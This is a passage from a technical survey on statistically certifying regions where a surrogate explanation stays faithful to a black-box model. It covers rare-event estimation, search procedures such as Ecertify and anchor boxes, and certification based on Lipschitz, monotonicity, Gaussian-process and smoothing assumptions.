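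The paper's other synthetic tests cannot show whether the search works well or its limit just happens to match the right answer. They use slopes of 0.9 and 0.5 with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, and in both cases a violation is again a sum above 1 or below −1, so the correct half-width is still 1/d. A constant explanation would be a better test. At θ = 0.75 with 100 features, its true half-width is 0.0025, but even with 10,000 uniform queries the search would usually accept cubes up to its limit of about 0.01, which is four times too wide.

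The zeroth-order results look more like those of a search that finds the corner. With 100 features, its average half-width falls from 0.05 to 0.025, 0.012 and 0.009 as Q grows, with almost no variation between runs. With 10 features, it returns exactly 0.1 with 100 or more queries. The experiment therefore shows that Ecertify is fast, but gives little support for the claim that its adaptive queries find the lowest fidelity in high dimensions.

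### Estimating very rare violations

Some users need the violating fraction to be far below 1%. At v0 = 10^−6 and δ = 1%, the zero-failure rule needs about 4.6 million queries. Estimating the violating fraction takes even more. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of 10^−r with an error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) random samples. Engineers who study rare failures have developed methods that need far fewer samples.

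*Multilevel splitting* approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris in 1951. In the 100-feature cube with w = 0.02, it could work like this:

1. Query 1,000 uniform inputs. About a tenth have fidelity below 0.95, so keep those.
2. Copy each survivor ten times and move every copy through the cube in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes fidelity back above 0.95. The copies are now roughly a random sample from the worst tenth of the cube.
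3. Find the level that a tenth of the copies fall below, which is now about 0.93, and repeat from there.
4. When the level reaches θ, multiply the shares from all the rounds.

Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, and the violating fraction in this cube is roughly 2 × 10^−19, so the method needs about 19 rounds. If ten steps per copy are enough, it would use fewer than 200,000 queries, whereas plain sampling would take more than 10^20.

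*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) adapted a version of splitting to neural networks and found that it accurately estimates the probability of a violation, even when violations are very rare. The method also produces examples of violations, which are often more useful to a developer than the probability.

Splitting needs a score that gets worse gradually, but label agreement is either 0 or 1, with no intermediate levels. For a compiled copy, the analyst would need the class scores and could use, for instance, the copy's score for the reference's label minus its highest score for any other label. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) notes that splitting methods often need careful choices of levels and steps.

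The estimate is not a certificate either. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), the product is unbiased under ideal independent sampling, so it is right on average over many runs. A single run can still be too low if all the early survivors move towards one failure region and none remain near a smaller one elsewhere.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, under which violations are common, and corrects for it afterwards. As *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) sets out, each violation counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original density and q is the new one. The estimate is the average of these weights over all M samples, with non-violations counting as zero:

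v̂ = (1/M) Σ p(x)/q(x), summing over the violations.

In the 100-feature cube, the analyst could tilt each feature's distribution towards its upper end until about half the inputs sum to more than 1. With around a thousand queries, the analyst could then estimate the probability of violations near that corner to within 10%. But violations are just as likely near the opposite corner, which the tilted distribution almost never samples, so the estimate would look precise but be half the true value. A mixture of two tilts, one towards each corner, fixes this if the analyst knows about both corners.

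When the model is unknown, the new distribution has to come from earlier queries or from an approximation that takes less computation. The slope study used a simpler calculation to choose where to sample, and needed only 300 runs of its computationally intensive model for its estimate of 0.00091. Fitting a linear approximation to the ordinary random sample alone gave 0.0016, so the approximation needed data from actual failures to be accurate in the tail.

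Missing a failure region is the main risk in recent work too. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests methods on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions. A method with a light-tailed sampling distribution missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavier-tailed distribution reached it more reliably. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with nested levels, as in splitting, for problems with several failure regions.

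*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for rare outputs of language models. If the new distribution rarely produces a type of failure that the original model produces more often, the few examples that appear have very large weights and make the estimate unstable. If none appear, the estimate is too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

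## Finding the largest region

To find the largest trust region, an analyst has to test a series of regions, using each result to choose the next one. Each additional test adds another chance of a false certificate. The search also gets much harder when the regions can have different shapes, so it is easiest to start with cubes, which differ only in size.

### Doubling and halving a cube

Ecertify tracks the largest half-width certified so far, w, and an upper limit on the half-widths still worth trying. After a pass, it doubles the half-width, or moves halfway to the upper limit if that is a smaller step. After a failure, it measures how far each feature of the worst input found is from the same feature of x0, and lowers the limit to the smallest of these distances that is greater than w. It then tries the midpoint between w and the new limit.

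In the two-feature example, the true half-width is 0.5. If the search starts at 0.2 and makes 1,000 uniform queries per test, it might go like this:

| Test | Half-width tried | Result | Worst input found | w | Upper limit | Next half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | pass | none | 0.20 | none | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | pass | none | 0.40 | none | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | fail | (0.79, 0.76) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
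| 4 | 0.58 | fail | (0.57, 0.56) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.48 | pass | none | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The search returns 0.48 here because the implementation by Dhurandhar and colleagues stops when the next half-width is within 0.1/d (0.05 for two features) of w. That cutoff suits this example, where it is a tenth of the true half-width. If the true half-width were 0.01, the search would return 0 as soon as the next half-width fell below 0.05.

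The starting size also limits how large a region the search can find. Dhurandhar and colleagues allow ten tests per search, so a search that starts at 0.001 can reach at most 0.512, even if every test passes.

The upper limit never rises, so one unlucky violation can end the search early. Suppose an input is a violation exactly when its first feature is more than 0.5 from x0. If the worst input in the third test is (0.79, 0.41), the limit drops to 0.41 because of the second feature, which has nothing to do with the violation. The search then returns 0.4 instead of a value near 0.5.

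Dhurandhar and colleagues also outline a search with a single query budget, for users who know an upper limit in advance. It queries the largest cube until it finds a violation, shrinks the cube to exclude that input, and continues with the remaining queries. When the budget runs out, it accepts the current cube. But if the last violation comes at query 990 of 1,000, only ten queries remain to test the cube it accepts.

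### Querying only the new shell

Each Ecertify test draws inputs from the larger cube but queries only those outside the cube already certified. The fraction of queries this saves equals the smaller cube's fraction of the larger cube's volume. When the half-width doubles, it saves a quarter of the queries with two features, but only about one in 8.4 million with the lender's 23.

The saving is greater when the two cubes are close in size. For half-widths of 0.48 and 0.52, the saving is 85% with two features and 16% with 23. In the two-feature example, violations make up 1% of the shell between the cubes but 0.15% of the larger cube. A thousand queries in the shell would almost certainly find a violation, whereas a thousand spread over the larger cube would miss them all about 23% of the time.

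Testing shells also checks the area around x0, which uniform queries over a large cube almost never reach when there are 23 features. A search that starts with a small cube and keeps doubling its size makes Q queries in each shell. If violations make up at most v0 of every shell, they also make up at most v0 of the whole cube, because the cube's violating fraction is a weighted average of the shells' fractions.

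The drawback is that Ecertify never queries the certified cube again. If the second test wrongly passes the shell from 0.2 to 0.4, every larger cube includes that shell's violations, and no later query can find them. Retesting the whole cube would give the search another chance to find them with two features, but hardly any chance with 23, because so few queries would land in the inner part.

Dhurandhar and colleagues calculate how likely a search is to come within ε of the lowest fidelity in the final cube. Samples in different shells are independent, so this probability is at least as high as the probability for any single shell. However, only queries in shells that contain low-fidelity inputs can raise the probability. The calculation also treats the certified shells as fixed, although the search selected them because their queries found no violations.

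### Each test spends error probability

By the union bound, ten tests with a 1% error probability each have up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false certificate, so an analyst who wants 99% confidence in the final answer has to account for every test in the search.

Li and colleagues run longer searches for compiled models. They test radius zero, then 0.1, and keep doubling the radius until a test fails to return YES or the radius reaches a cap of four times the length of the input vector. They then bisect to within 0.1. The cap and the resolution limit each search to a maximum of 22 to 32 tests, depending on the input. At 99% confidence per test, the union bound guarantees only 68% to 78% confidence for the whole search.

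Dividing δ by the maximum number of tests restores 99% confidence. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this took 1.49 to 1.54 times as many samples and changed the radius by less than 1%. The increase is modest because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, most of their reported radii come from searches that use the full δ for every test.

A search often needs fewer tests than the maximum. One that ends at a radius of 6.0 takes 13 tests: one at radius zero, seven at radii from 0.1 to 6.4, and five bisections. The analyst doesn't know the number beforehand, so an equal division has to allow for the longest possible search. Most of the samples are used near the boundary, where the evidence is unclear. Inconclusive tests used 61% of the samples in these searches.

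An analyst can avoid dividing δ by listing the cube sizes before the search, testing them in that order and stopping at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes this method, *fixed-sequence testing*, for choosing the settings of a predictive model. Suppose the seventh cube on the list is the first with too many violations. The search can wrongly certify a cube only if the seventh passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The whole search therefore has an error probability of at most δ, however long the list is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the analyst must fix the sequence before looking at the data.

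The doubling phase of a search meets this condition, but bisection does not, because it continues after failures and chooses each size from earlier results. A fixed sequence can take many more tests than bisection to reach the same precision. Between radii of 3.2 and 6.4, at a resolution of 0.1, bisection needs five tests, whereas working upwards in steps of 0.1 could take more than 30. Bisecting with a divided δ therefore usually needs fewer queries overall.

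### When a larger region passes and a smaller one fails

Bisection assumes that if one size fails, every larger size fails too. This is true of worst-case certificates but not always of volume certificates, because a region can grow faster than the violations inside it.

Li and colleagues give an example on a line with x0 = 0, where an input is a violation if its distance from 0 is more than 1 and at most 2. Violations make up half of the interval at radius 2, 5% at radius 20 and 1% at radius 100, so the interval at radius 100 meets a tolerated fraction of 1%. A doubling search that starts at a radius of 0.1 would end near 1. One that starts at 1,000 would probably pass its first test with 459 queries, although half of the inputs within 2 of the centre are violations.

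With more features, a small increase in the cube's size is enough to make the violation rate low. Suppose there are 23 features, and the violations are exactly the inputs between the cubes of half-width 1 and 2. Violations then fill practically the whole cube of half-width 2, but only 0.6% of the cube of half-width 2.5. A user who assumed that the larger cube's certificate also applied to the smaller cube would be wrong about almost every input in it.

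Li and colleagues therefore report the largest radius they tested and certified, and each certificate applies only to its own radius. Starting with a small radius and testing shells reduces the danger, because a shell made up mostly of violations will fail its test when the search reaches it.

### A separate interval for each feature

A cube has to be small in every feature if the approximation is sensitive to even one of them. Suppose fidelity is 1 − 0.25 |x1 + 0.1 x2|, so the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first. At θ = 0.75, the largest cube has a half-width of 0.91 and an area of about 3.3. A box with half-widths of 0.5 in x1 and 5 in x2 also contains no violations, and its area is 10.

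Havasi and colleagues call such boxes *anchor boxes*. An anchor box has to contain x0, but not necessarily at its centre. They compare boxes by volume, the product of the interval lengths. Recording a feature in months instead of years multiplies every box's volume by 12, so it does not change which box is largest. A feature that doesn't affect fidelity could make the volume infinite, so they limit each feature to the range found in the data.

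Even in simple cases there may be no single largest box. In the original two-feature example, the square from −0.5 to 0.5 in both features has an area of 1 and contains no violations. The same is true of the box in which x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 0. The two boxes share only a quarter of their area, and the explained input is at the centre of the first and at a corner of the second.

### Why the largest box is hard to find

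Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to find the largest box grows exponentially with the number of features. They prove this by hiding one large box among many possible ones.

Suppose there are four features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, with x0 at 0. A feature is "high" if it is above some number r. The explanation is faithful when at most one feature is high, and also when one particular pair is high and the other two features are not, but the analyst doesn't know which pair. The largest box lets that pair run up to 1 and the other two features up to r, so its volume is r². If the analyst doesn't find the pair, only one feature can run up to 1, and the volume is r³.

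Each query has one particular set of high features, so it can check at most one of the six pairs. With d features, the hidden set contains half of them, and the number of possible sets is d choose d/2. This is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. If the hidden set is random, finding it takes, on average, about half as many queries as there are possible sets.

This bound applies to algorithms that must, for any pair of models, find a box that contains no violations and whose volume is within a factor r of the largest. Havasi and colleagues say a similar problem arises when some violations are allowed, but they do not prove it. A model with a simpler pattern of errors could be much easier to search.

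They describe the search as infeasible for 10 to 30 features. The bound supports this for 30 features but not for 10, where it is 252 queries, fewer than the 459 needed for one zero-failure test at 99% purity. The search may still be difficult with 10 features for other reasons.

### Building a box from smaller ones

Havasi and colleagues' algorithm looks for the largest region by solving the problem for a few features at a time. This avoids a failure they found when sampling the whole input space and choosing the largest box that contains no sampled violations. With many features, the samples leave large gaps, and the chosen boxes almost always consist mainly of violations.

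The method splits the features at random into two halves and keeps splitting until each part has one feature. For each feature, it finds an interval while holding the others at their values in x0. These intervals then limit the search for boxes in which two features vary together, and so on.

The algorithm merges two larger groups by adding one feature at a time. To merge {A, B} with {C, D}, it solves for {A, B, C}, then {C, D, A}, and then twice for all four features, each time within the bounds already found. Adding features gradually keeps the search space from becoming much larger than the box inside it. Four features require 12 of these smaller searches, and ten require 40.

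Each smaller search has the following steps:

1. Query random inputs within the current bounds until 100 of them are faithful, and keep any violations found along the way.
2. Find the box around x0 that contains the most faithful inputs and no known violations.
3. Push each side outwards until it meets a known violation or the outer bound.
4. Draw fresh inputs from the box and apply the zero-failure rule.
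5. If any are violations, add them to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses a maximum-box algorithm that Eckstein and colleagues published in 2002. It explores a tree of possible lower and upper bounds and skips branches that cannot improve on the best box so far. The tree can be very large, so Havasi and colleagues stop the search after a fixed number of branching points, 100 in most of their experiments. Stopping early may give a smaller box but does not weaken the certificate, which depends only on the fresh inputs in step 4.

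The number of tests is unknown in advance, so the algorithm cannot divide δ equally among them. Test number i instead gets

δᵢ = δ / (S · i · log²(i + 1)),

where S, about 3.39, is the constant that makes all the shares add up to δ. The first test gets about 61% of δ and the tenth about 0.5%. At 99% purity and 99% overall confidence, the first test needs 507 queries, the tenth about 980 and the hundredth about 1,340. The search can therefore run as many tests as it needs, at a slowly rising price.

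Havasi and colleagues say the count i must continue through the whole search, although their pseudocode restarts it for each smaller search. Restarting is enough to protect the final box if the last search covers all the features. Earlier boxes only guide the search, so errors in them do not make the final certificate false.

The method works best under a condition they call *nestedness*. It requires that the largest box for a group of features, looked at in only some of those features, fits inside the largest box for those features alone. An invented example with three features, all 0 at x0, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the explanation is faithful in two overlapping boxes:

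| | A up to | B up to | C up to | Area in A and B | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat box | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Tall box | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the algorithm starts with A and B, it chooses the flat box because its area is larger, and this choice limits B to 1. The largest box it can then find has sides of length 1, so its volume is half that of the tall box. A run that starts with B and C could find the tall box. If nestedness holds, the algorithm would find the largest box given unlimited samples and computation.

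### How large the boxes were

Havasi and colleagues tested the algorithm on five datasets with 4 to 30 features. The reference models were random forests. The surrogates were logistic regressions or small decision trees, fitted to samples around each of 20 inputs. The user settings were 99% purity and 99% confidence.

They compared anchor boxes with two simpler regions. One was a ball around the input, which they enlarged in steps. The other was a greedy box, which started small and moved its sides outwards one step at a time for as long as it kept passing the test. The results give the ball first, then the greedy box, then the anchor box:

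| Dataset (features) | Surrogate | Volume (log10) | Queries (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | linear | −0.7 / 0.8 / 1.4 | 56 / 187 / 16 |
| Iris (4) | tree | −0.3 / 1.2 / 1.7 | 58 / 188 / 13 |
| Diabetes (10) | linear | −2.7 / 0.4 / 4.7 | 57 / 498 / 52 |
| Diabetes (10) | tree | −1.3 / 0.3 / 5.6 | 59 / 497 / 38 |
| Boston housing (13) | linear | −5.7 / −0.4 / 5.5 | 55 / 678 / 75 |
| Boston housing (13) | tree | −4.2 / 0.6 / 6.9 | 57 / 683 / 51 |
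| Wine (13) | linear | 1.8 / 3.7 / 7.2 | 64 / 688 / 70 |
| Wine (13) | tree | 2.7 / 4.3 / 7.5 | 65 / 682 / 59 |
| Cancer (30) | linear | 4.6 / 6.2 / 20.9 | 67 / 1,700 / 245 |
| Cancer (30) | tree | 4.6 / 8.6 / 21.5 | 67 / 1,686 / 206 |

The anchor box had the largest average volume in all ten comparisons. The differences in volume look enormous partly because small differences in interval length multiply across many features. For the linear surrogate on the Boston data, the anchor box had about 800,000 times the volume of the greedy box, but its intervals were only about 2.8 times as long. The intervals were about three times as long on the cancer data and about 1.4 times as long on iris.

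The ball's shape also puts it at a disadvantage. With 30 features, a ball that just fits inside a cube fills only about 2 × 10^−14 of the cube's volume. The experiments do not include a cube, so they do not show how much separate intervals improve on Ecertify's regions.

Havasi and colleagues say their anchor box needed the fewest queries on four of the five datasets, but this is true only for the tree surrogates. For the linear surrogates, it needed the fewest only on iris and diabetes, and the ball needed fewer on the other three. When a neural network replaced the random forest, the anchor box needed the fewest on those two datasets for both kinds of surrogate. It always needed far fewer than the greedy box.

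A large region is useful only if it contains inputs that actually occur. One experiment generated five clusters of points and measured how much of the explained input's cluster each region covered. With ten features and a linear surrogate as the reference, the anchor box covered 53% of the cluster on average, the greedy box 14% and the ball 0.5%. With a neural network as the reference, the anchor box covered 32%.

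Another experiment used a rule for which the largest possible box can be calculated. With ten features, the largest box without violations had a volume of 10^5.0, and the largest with 99% purity had a volume of 10^6.2. The algorithm found boxes with volumes between 10^4.9 and 10^5.3. With 30 features, the corresponding maximums were 10^22.2 and 10^33.6, and the algorithm's boxes reached at most 10^23.9.

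The boxes were therefore close to the largest ones without violations. With 30 features, however, they were far smaller than the 99% rule allowed, partly because step 2 excludes every known violation. So a user who accepts 1% violations gets a much smaller region than the largest one available. The searches with 30 features took between about 590,000 and 1.06 million queries.

### Explanations that hide a feature

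The intervals of an anchor box can show that an explanation leaves out an important feature. Suppose the lender's formula gives zero weight to a feature that the model uses. Changing that feature changes the model's score but not the formula's, so the box has to be narrow along that feature.

For each dataset, Havasi and colleagues chose the feature with the largest weight in a logistic regression and fitted a linear surrogate that ignored it. They then computed boxes against an honest reference model, which also ignored the feature, as the explanation claimed, and a dishonest one, which used it. On all five datasets, the interval for that feature was much shorter with the dishonest model.

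They kept only inputs for which the dishonest model was at most 80% confident and the surrogate disagreed with it over a substantial part of the feature's range. An analyst who suspected that feature could therefore have found the disagreement by varying it alone. The box is more useful when the analyst doesn't know which feature to suspect, because it gives an interval for every feature.

A short interval does not prove that an explanation is dishonest. For one input in the Boston data, the honest model also had a short interval, because the algorithm does not always find the largest box. A long interval is stronger evidence, since the whole box has passed the statistical test.

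### Other shapes

Boxes cannot follow a diagonal boundary. In the original example, the explanation is faithful wherever x1 + x2 lies between −1 and 1, which is an infinite diagonal band. A box can cover only part of this band, but two diagonal cuts would describe it exactly.

*RbX* (Lemhadri et al., 2022) builds regions from cuts of this kind. Its region approximates the set of inputs where the model's prediction stays close to its prediction at x0, so the reference model is a constant. The search starts from a set of sample inputs, such as a dataset, and rescales the features so that each has a standard deviation of 1. For every sample whose prediction differs too much from the one at x0, it bisects the line from that sample to x0 to find a point on the boundary. Starting with the closest boundary point, it makes flat cuts at these points until the cuts enclose a polytope, a region with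 flat sides.

How far each feature must change to leave the polytope then shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature. *RbX* finds each boundary point to high accuracy with few queries. But bisection finds only one crossing on each line, so it could miss a stretch closer to x0 where the model's output leaves the accepted range and then returns. The polytope is therefore a candidate region, and certifying it would require a separate test on fresh inputs. It is also harder to use than a box, because checking a new applicant means calculating a weighted sum for each cut instead of comparing 23 numbers with their limits.

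Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that Ecertify could search for boxes or balls too, if it also tracked which parts have passed or failed. They also suggest searching for cubes in the compressed representation learned by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them. Those cubes would correspond to irregular regions in the original features, which might match realistic inputs better.

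Li and colleagues can change the region by changing only how they draw inputs. In one experiment, they varied just the nine pixels in the top-left corner of an image. For text, they set a probability of replacing each token (a word or part of a word) with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the model's numerical representation, and searched for the highest probability that passed. This search does not enlarge the region, because every positive probability below 100% allows the same set of texts and changes only how likely each one is.

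## What assumptions about the model add

Random queries support only volume certificates, because an arbitrary model can do anything between two tested inputs. An analyst who knows something about the model's shape can rule out some of that behaviour. For example, if she knows how fast the output can change, each query also limits what the output can be at nearby inputs, so a finite number of queries can prove that a region contains no violations.

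### A limit on the rate of change

A function g has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

Suppose fidelity obeys such a limit with constant K. If a query at x finds fidelity f(x), then fidelity at distance r from x is at least f(x) − Kr. It therefore stays at or above θ within a distance of

(f(x) − θ) / K.

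With f(x) = 0.95, θ = 0.75 and K = 2, one query certifies every input within 0.1 of x. This worst-case certificate has no error probability, but it is only as reliable as the value of K.

Dhurandhar and colleagues use the same idea to give Ecertify a starting region that needs no search. They assume that the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, and that the explanation is linear with weights α and matches the model exactly at x0. Both functions start from the same value at x0, so the gap between them at another input y is at most the sum of their two changes:

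|g(y) − e(y)| ≤ |g(y) − g(x0)| + |e(y) − e(x0)| ≤ (L + ‖α‖) ‖y − x0‖.

Fidelity is at least θ wherever this gap is at most 1 − θ, which holds within a radius of

(1 − θ) / (‖α‖ + L).

If the explanation misses the model's output at x0 by an amount b, the numerator shrinks to 1 − θ − b.

In the example with a known answer, g has a slope of 1 in each of d features, so L = √d. The explanation's slopes of 0.75 give ‖α‖ = 0.75√d. At θ = 0.75 the radius is 0.25/(1.75√d), or 1/(7√d). The largest cube inside a ball has a half-width of 1/√d times the radius, which is 1/(7d) here, while the true half-width is 1/d.

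The factor of seven arises because the calculation bounds the two functions separately, as interval arithmetic does. Their difference has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.25√d. Dividing 0.25 by this constant gives a radius of 1/√d and a half-width of 1/d, which is exact. But the analyst would need a bound on the difference itself, which L alone does not provide.

With 23 features, the free region fills only about one part in 2.7 × 10^19 of the true cube, so it saves practically no queries. It is still useful because it covers the inputs most similar to x0, which uniform queries almost never reach.

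A safe value of L is hard to get. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021, *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*) note that the exact constant is rarely known for a black-box function, and they assume only that the user knows an upper limit. It cannot be found from queries, because the steepest slope in a sample may be less than the steepest slope overall, which is also a problem for CLEVER. The model's owner could compute an upper limit from the weights and disclose it.

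Some models have no finite limit on how fast their output can change. The credit model that Dhurandhar and colleagues tested is one example, because it is a set of boosted decision trees and its output jumps. Label agreement also jumps, between 0 and 1, so this approach cannot certify that a compiled copy returns the same labels.

### The cost of covering a region

To certify a larger region, the analyst has to cover it with the neighbourhoods of many queries. Suppose that fidelity never changes by more than the largest change in any one feature, that θ = 0.75, and that the explanation is perfect, so every query returns a fidelity of 1. Each query then certifies a cube of half-width 0.25, and covering a cube of half-width 1 takes 4^d queries. That is 16 queries with two features and about 7 × 10^13 with 23. At a million queries per second, certifying one applicant's explanation would take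 more than two years.

Choosing the queries more cleverly does not help. With fewer than 4^d queries, some input in the large cube is more than 0.25 away from all of them. Fidelity could dip just below 0.75 there and still be 1 at every tested input without breaking the limit. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) uses a similar construction, with a single bump hidden in one of many cells, to prove a lower bound for optimisation with noisy measurements.

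A loose Lipschitz constant also increases the number of queries needed. If K is twice as large as necessary, the small cubes are half as wide, and the number of queries grows by a factor of 2^d, or 8.4 million for 23 features.

Bachoc and colleagues study the same cost in the search for a function's maximum. On a constant function, the first query already finds the maximum. Proving that nothing exceeds it by more than ε takes about (L/ε)^d queries, because a bump could hide in any gap. For a function h with maximum h*, they show that the number of queries is nearly proportional to

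∫ dx / (h* − h(x) + ε)^d.

Their lower bound applies to every algorithm that certifies its answer, and becomes weaker as L gets closer to the function's true constant.

For trust regions, h is the gap between the model and the explanation. Inputs where the gap is far below its maximum add little to the integral. With one feature between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the integral is 100 if the gap is constant but only about 4.6 if the gap rises steadily from 0 to 1. An explanation that is equally good everywhere is therefore among those that need the most queries to certify.

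The algorithm that achieves this saving divides the region into cells, uses L to calculate an upper limit on h in each one, and repeatedly splits the cell with the highest limit. Bachoc and colleagues say their lower bound suggests that no certified algorithm can adapt to an unknown L, so L has to come from outside the search.

### Monotone models

Some assumptions avoid the need for exponentially many queries. A model is *monotone* in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the model's output. A lender might require this for the number of satisfactory accounts. If a model is monotone in every feature, its output anywhere in a cube lies between its values at the lowest and highest corners, so two queries bound it throughout.

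In the running example, those two values are −dw and dw, while the explanation ranges from −0.75dw to 0.75dw. The gap is at most 1.75dw, so it is within 0.25 when w ≤ 1/(7d). This is the same half-width as before, but the analyst did not need L to get it. If she also knew that the model's slopes were never below the explanation's, the difference would be monotone too, and she could certify the full half-width of 1/d with the same two queries.

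*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies models with binary features and a binary output. It defines a certificate for an input as a set of its features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. A constant explanation therefore matches the model on every input that shares those values. A certificate with fewer features covers a larger region of inputs.

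If a model is monotone and approves an applicant, an analyst can use one query to check whether a proposed subset of the applicant's features is enough to guarantee approval. The analyst keeps those features and sets every other feature to 0. If the model still approves, it must approve whatever the values of the other features.

Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, turn this check into a fast search. Suppose an applicant has eight features, all equal to 1, and the model approves whenever features 3 and 6 are both 1. The algorithm works as follows:

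1. Set all features to 0, then use binary search to find how many must return to 1, in order, before the model approves. The search stops at feature 6, so keep feature 6.
2. With feature 6 held at 1, repeat the search over features 1 to 5. It stops at feature 3, so keep that too.
3. Query the model with only features 3 and 6 equal to 1. It approves, so these two features are the certificate.

The cost depends on k, a number of features that is enough to certify the output for any input. With n features in total, the bounds are:

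| Model and access | Order of queries needed |
|---|---|
| Monotone, removing one feature at a time | n |
| Monotone, Blanc and colleagues | at most k^8 log n |
| Monotone, Gupta and Manoj | k log n, which is optimal |
| Any model, with chosen queries | at least 2^k + k log n |
| Monotone, with random examples only | at least 2^k + k log n |

With n = 1,000 and k = 5, Gupta and Manoj's algorithm uses at most about 55 queries. The k^8 in the earlier bound is 390,625, so that bound improves on removing features one at a time only when there are very many features. The last row shows that the analyst must be able to choose the inputs even when the model is monotone.

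Finding the shortest certificate for one particular input is harder than finding one of size k. Gupta and Manoj prove that it can take half as many queries as there are sets of that size, even for a monotone model. Their proof resembles the hidden-box argument of Havasi and colleagues.

*Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees* (Lange, 2025) analyzes how long it takes to find the nearest input that receives a different decision. The distance to that input limits how far a constant explanation can hold. The search time grows as S raised to a power proportional to this distance, where S is the model's sensitivity, a discrete version of the Lipschitz constant. A nearby change of decision can therefore be quick to find even when the model has many features. Lange also proves a lower bound of the same form on the search time.

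### Gaussian processes

Assuming that fidelity is probably smooth is weaker than assuming a Lipschitz limit. *Level-set estimation* uses this kind of assumption to find the whole set of inputs where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, whatever the set's shape. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) applies this method to early cancer trials. For fidelity, the set would contain every input where the explanation is good enough, and the trust region would be the largest cube around x0 that fits inside it.

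The usual assumption is that the function is a random draw from a *Gaussian process*, which means that its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. After some queries, the process gives every other input an expected value m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). The analyst can count x as above the threshold if

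m(x) − β s(x) ≥ θ,

where a larger β requires more confidence.

Suppose the analyst assumes a mean fidelity of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.25, and a correlation of ρ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) between inputs a distance r apart. She makes one query at x0 and finds a fidelity of 1. At distance r from x0, the expected fidelity is then 0.75 + 0.25ρ and the standard deviation is 0.25√(1 − ρ²). With β = 2 and θ = 0.75, the rule accepts inputs where ρ is at least 0.894, which means r is at most 0.47ℓ. The analyst chose the length scale ℓ, and doubling it would double the radius of the accepted region without a new query.

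Straddle, a common rule for choosing the next query, selects the input with the highest βs(x) − |m(x) − θ|. This favours inputs whose fidelity is uncertain or close to the threshold.

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with small boxes that follow the threshold boundary. These boxes, called trust regions, direct the search but do not certify anything. If the function is a draw from the assumed process, the method classifies an input outside the boxes correctly, up to a margin, with a probability that depends on β. The margin shrinks as the search places more boxes. But the guarantee applies to one input at a time, so it does not show that a whole region is free of violations. It also excludes the boxes, where classification is hardest.

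Computation also limits the method. The time for Gaussian-process calculations grows with the cube of the number of queries, so twice as many queries take about eight times as long. On two test functions with 1,000 inputs, Straddle alone found almost none of the set above the threshold, and a method based on neural networks ran out of memory. The method of Ngo and colleagues took more than seven hours on each function.

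Smoothness assumptions do not remove the covering problem either. Tavory and Cohen (2026) explain in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* that the gaps between n queries shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 23 features, a thousand queries shrink the gaps by about a quarter. They find that guaranteed limits over the whole space become weak beyond a few features with only tens or hundreds of queries.

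The paper also measures the effect of choosing the kernel from the same queries that support the certificate, which claims that the best value found is close to the maximum. Across 512 random seeds, this gave a correct certificate 26.7% of the time and a false one 18.3% of the time. The paper's alternative fixes a list of candidate models in advance, tests how well each one's limits hold for the next observation, drops those that fail, and uses the most conservative of the rest. This reduced false certificates to 9.1%, with 28.0% correct. The guarantee still requires at least one candidate on the list to be valid.

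### Averaging over noise

*Randomised smoothing* creates a smooth function instead of assuming one. It replaces the fidelity at x with an average over nearby inputs:

f̄(x) = the average of f(x + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each feature. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so the analyst sets any negative fidelity to 0. Even if f jumps, f̄ changes gradually, because the noisy inputs around two neighbouring centres mostly overlap.

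Suppose f̄(x0) = 0.95. The certified radius depends on how quickly this average could fall. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that the worst case has a flat boundary, with a score of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. For 95% of the noisy inputs around x0 to score 1, the boundary must be 1.645σ away. After a move of r towards it, the remaining distance is 1.645σ − r. The average stays at or above 0.75 as long as this distance is at least 0.674σ, so r can be as large as 0.970σ. In general,

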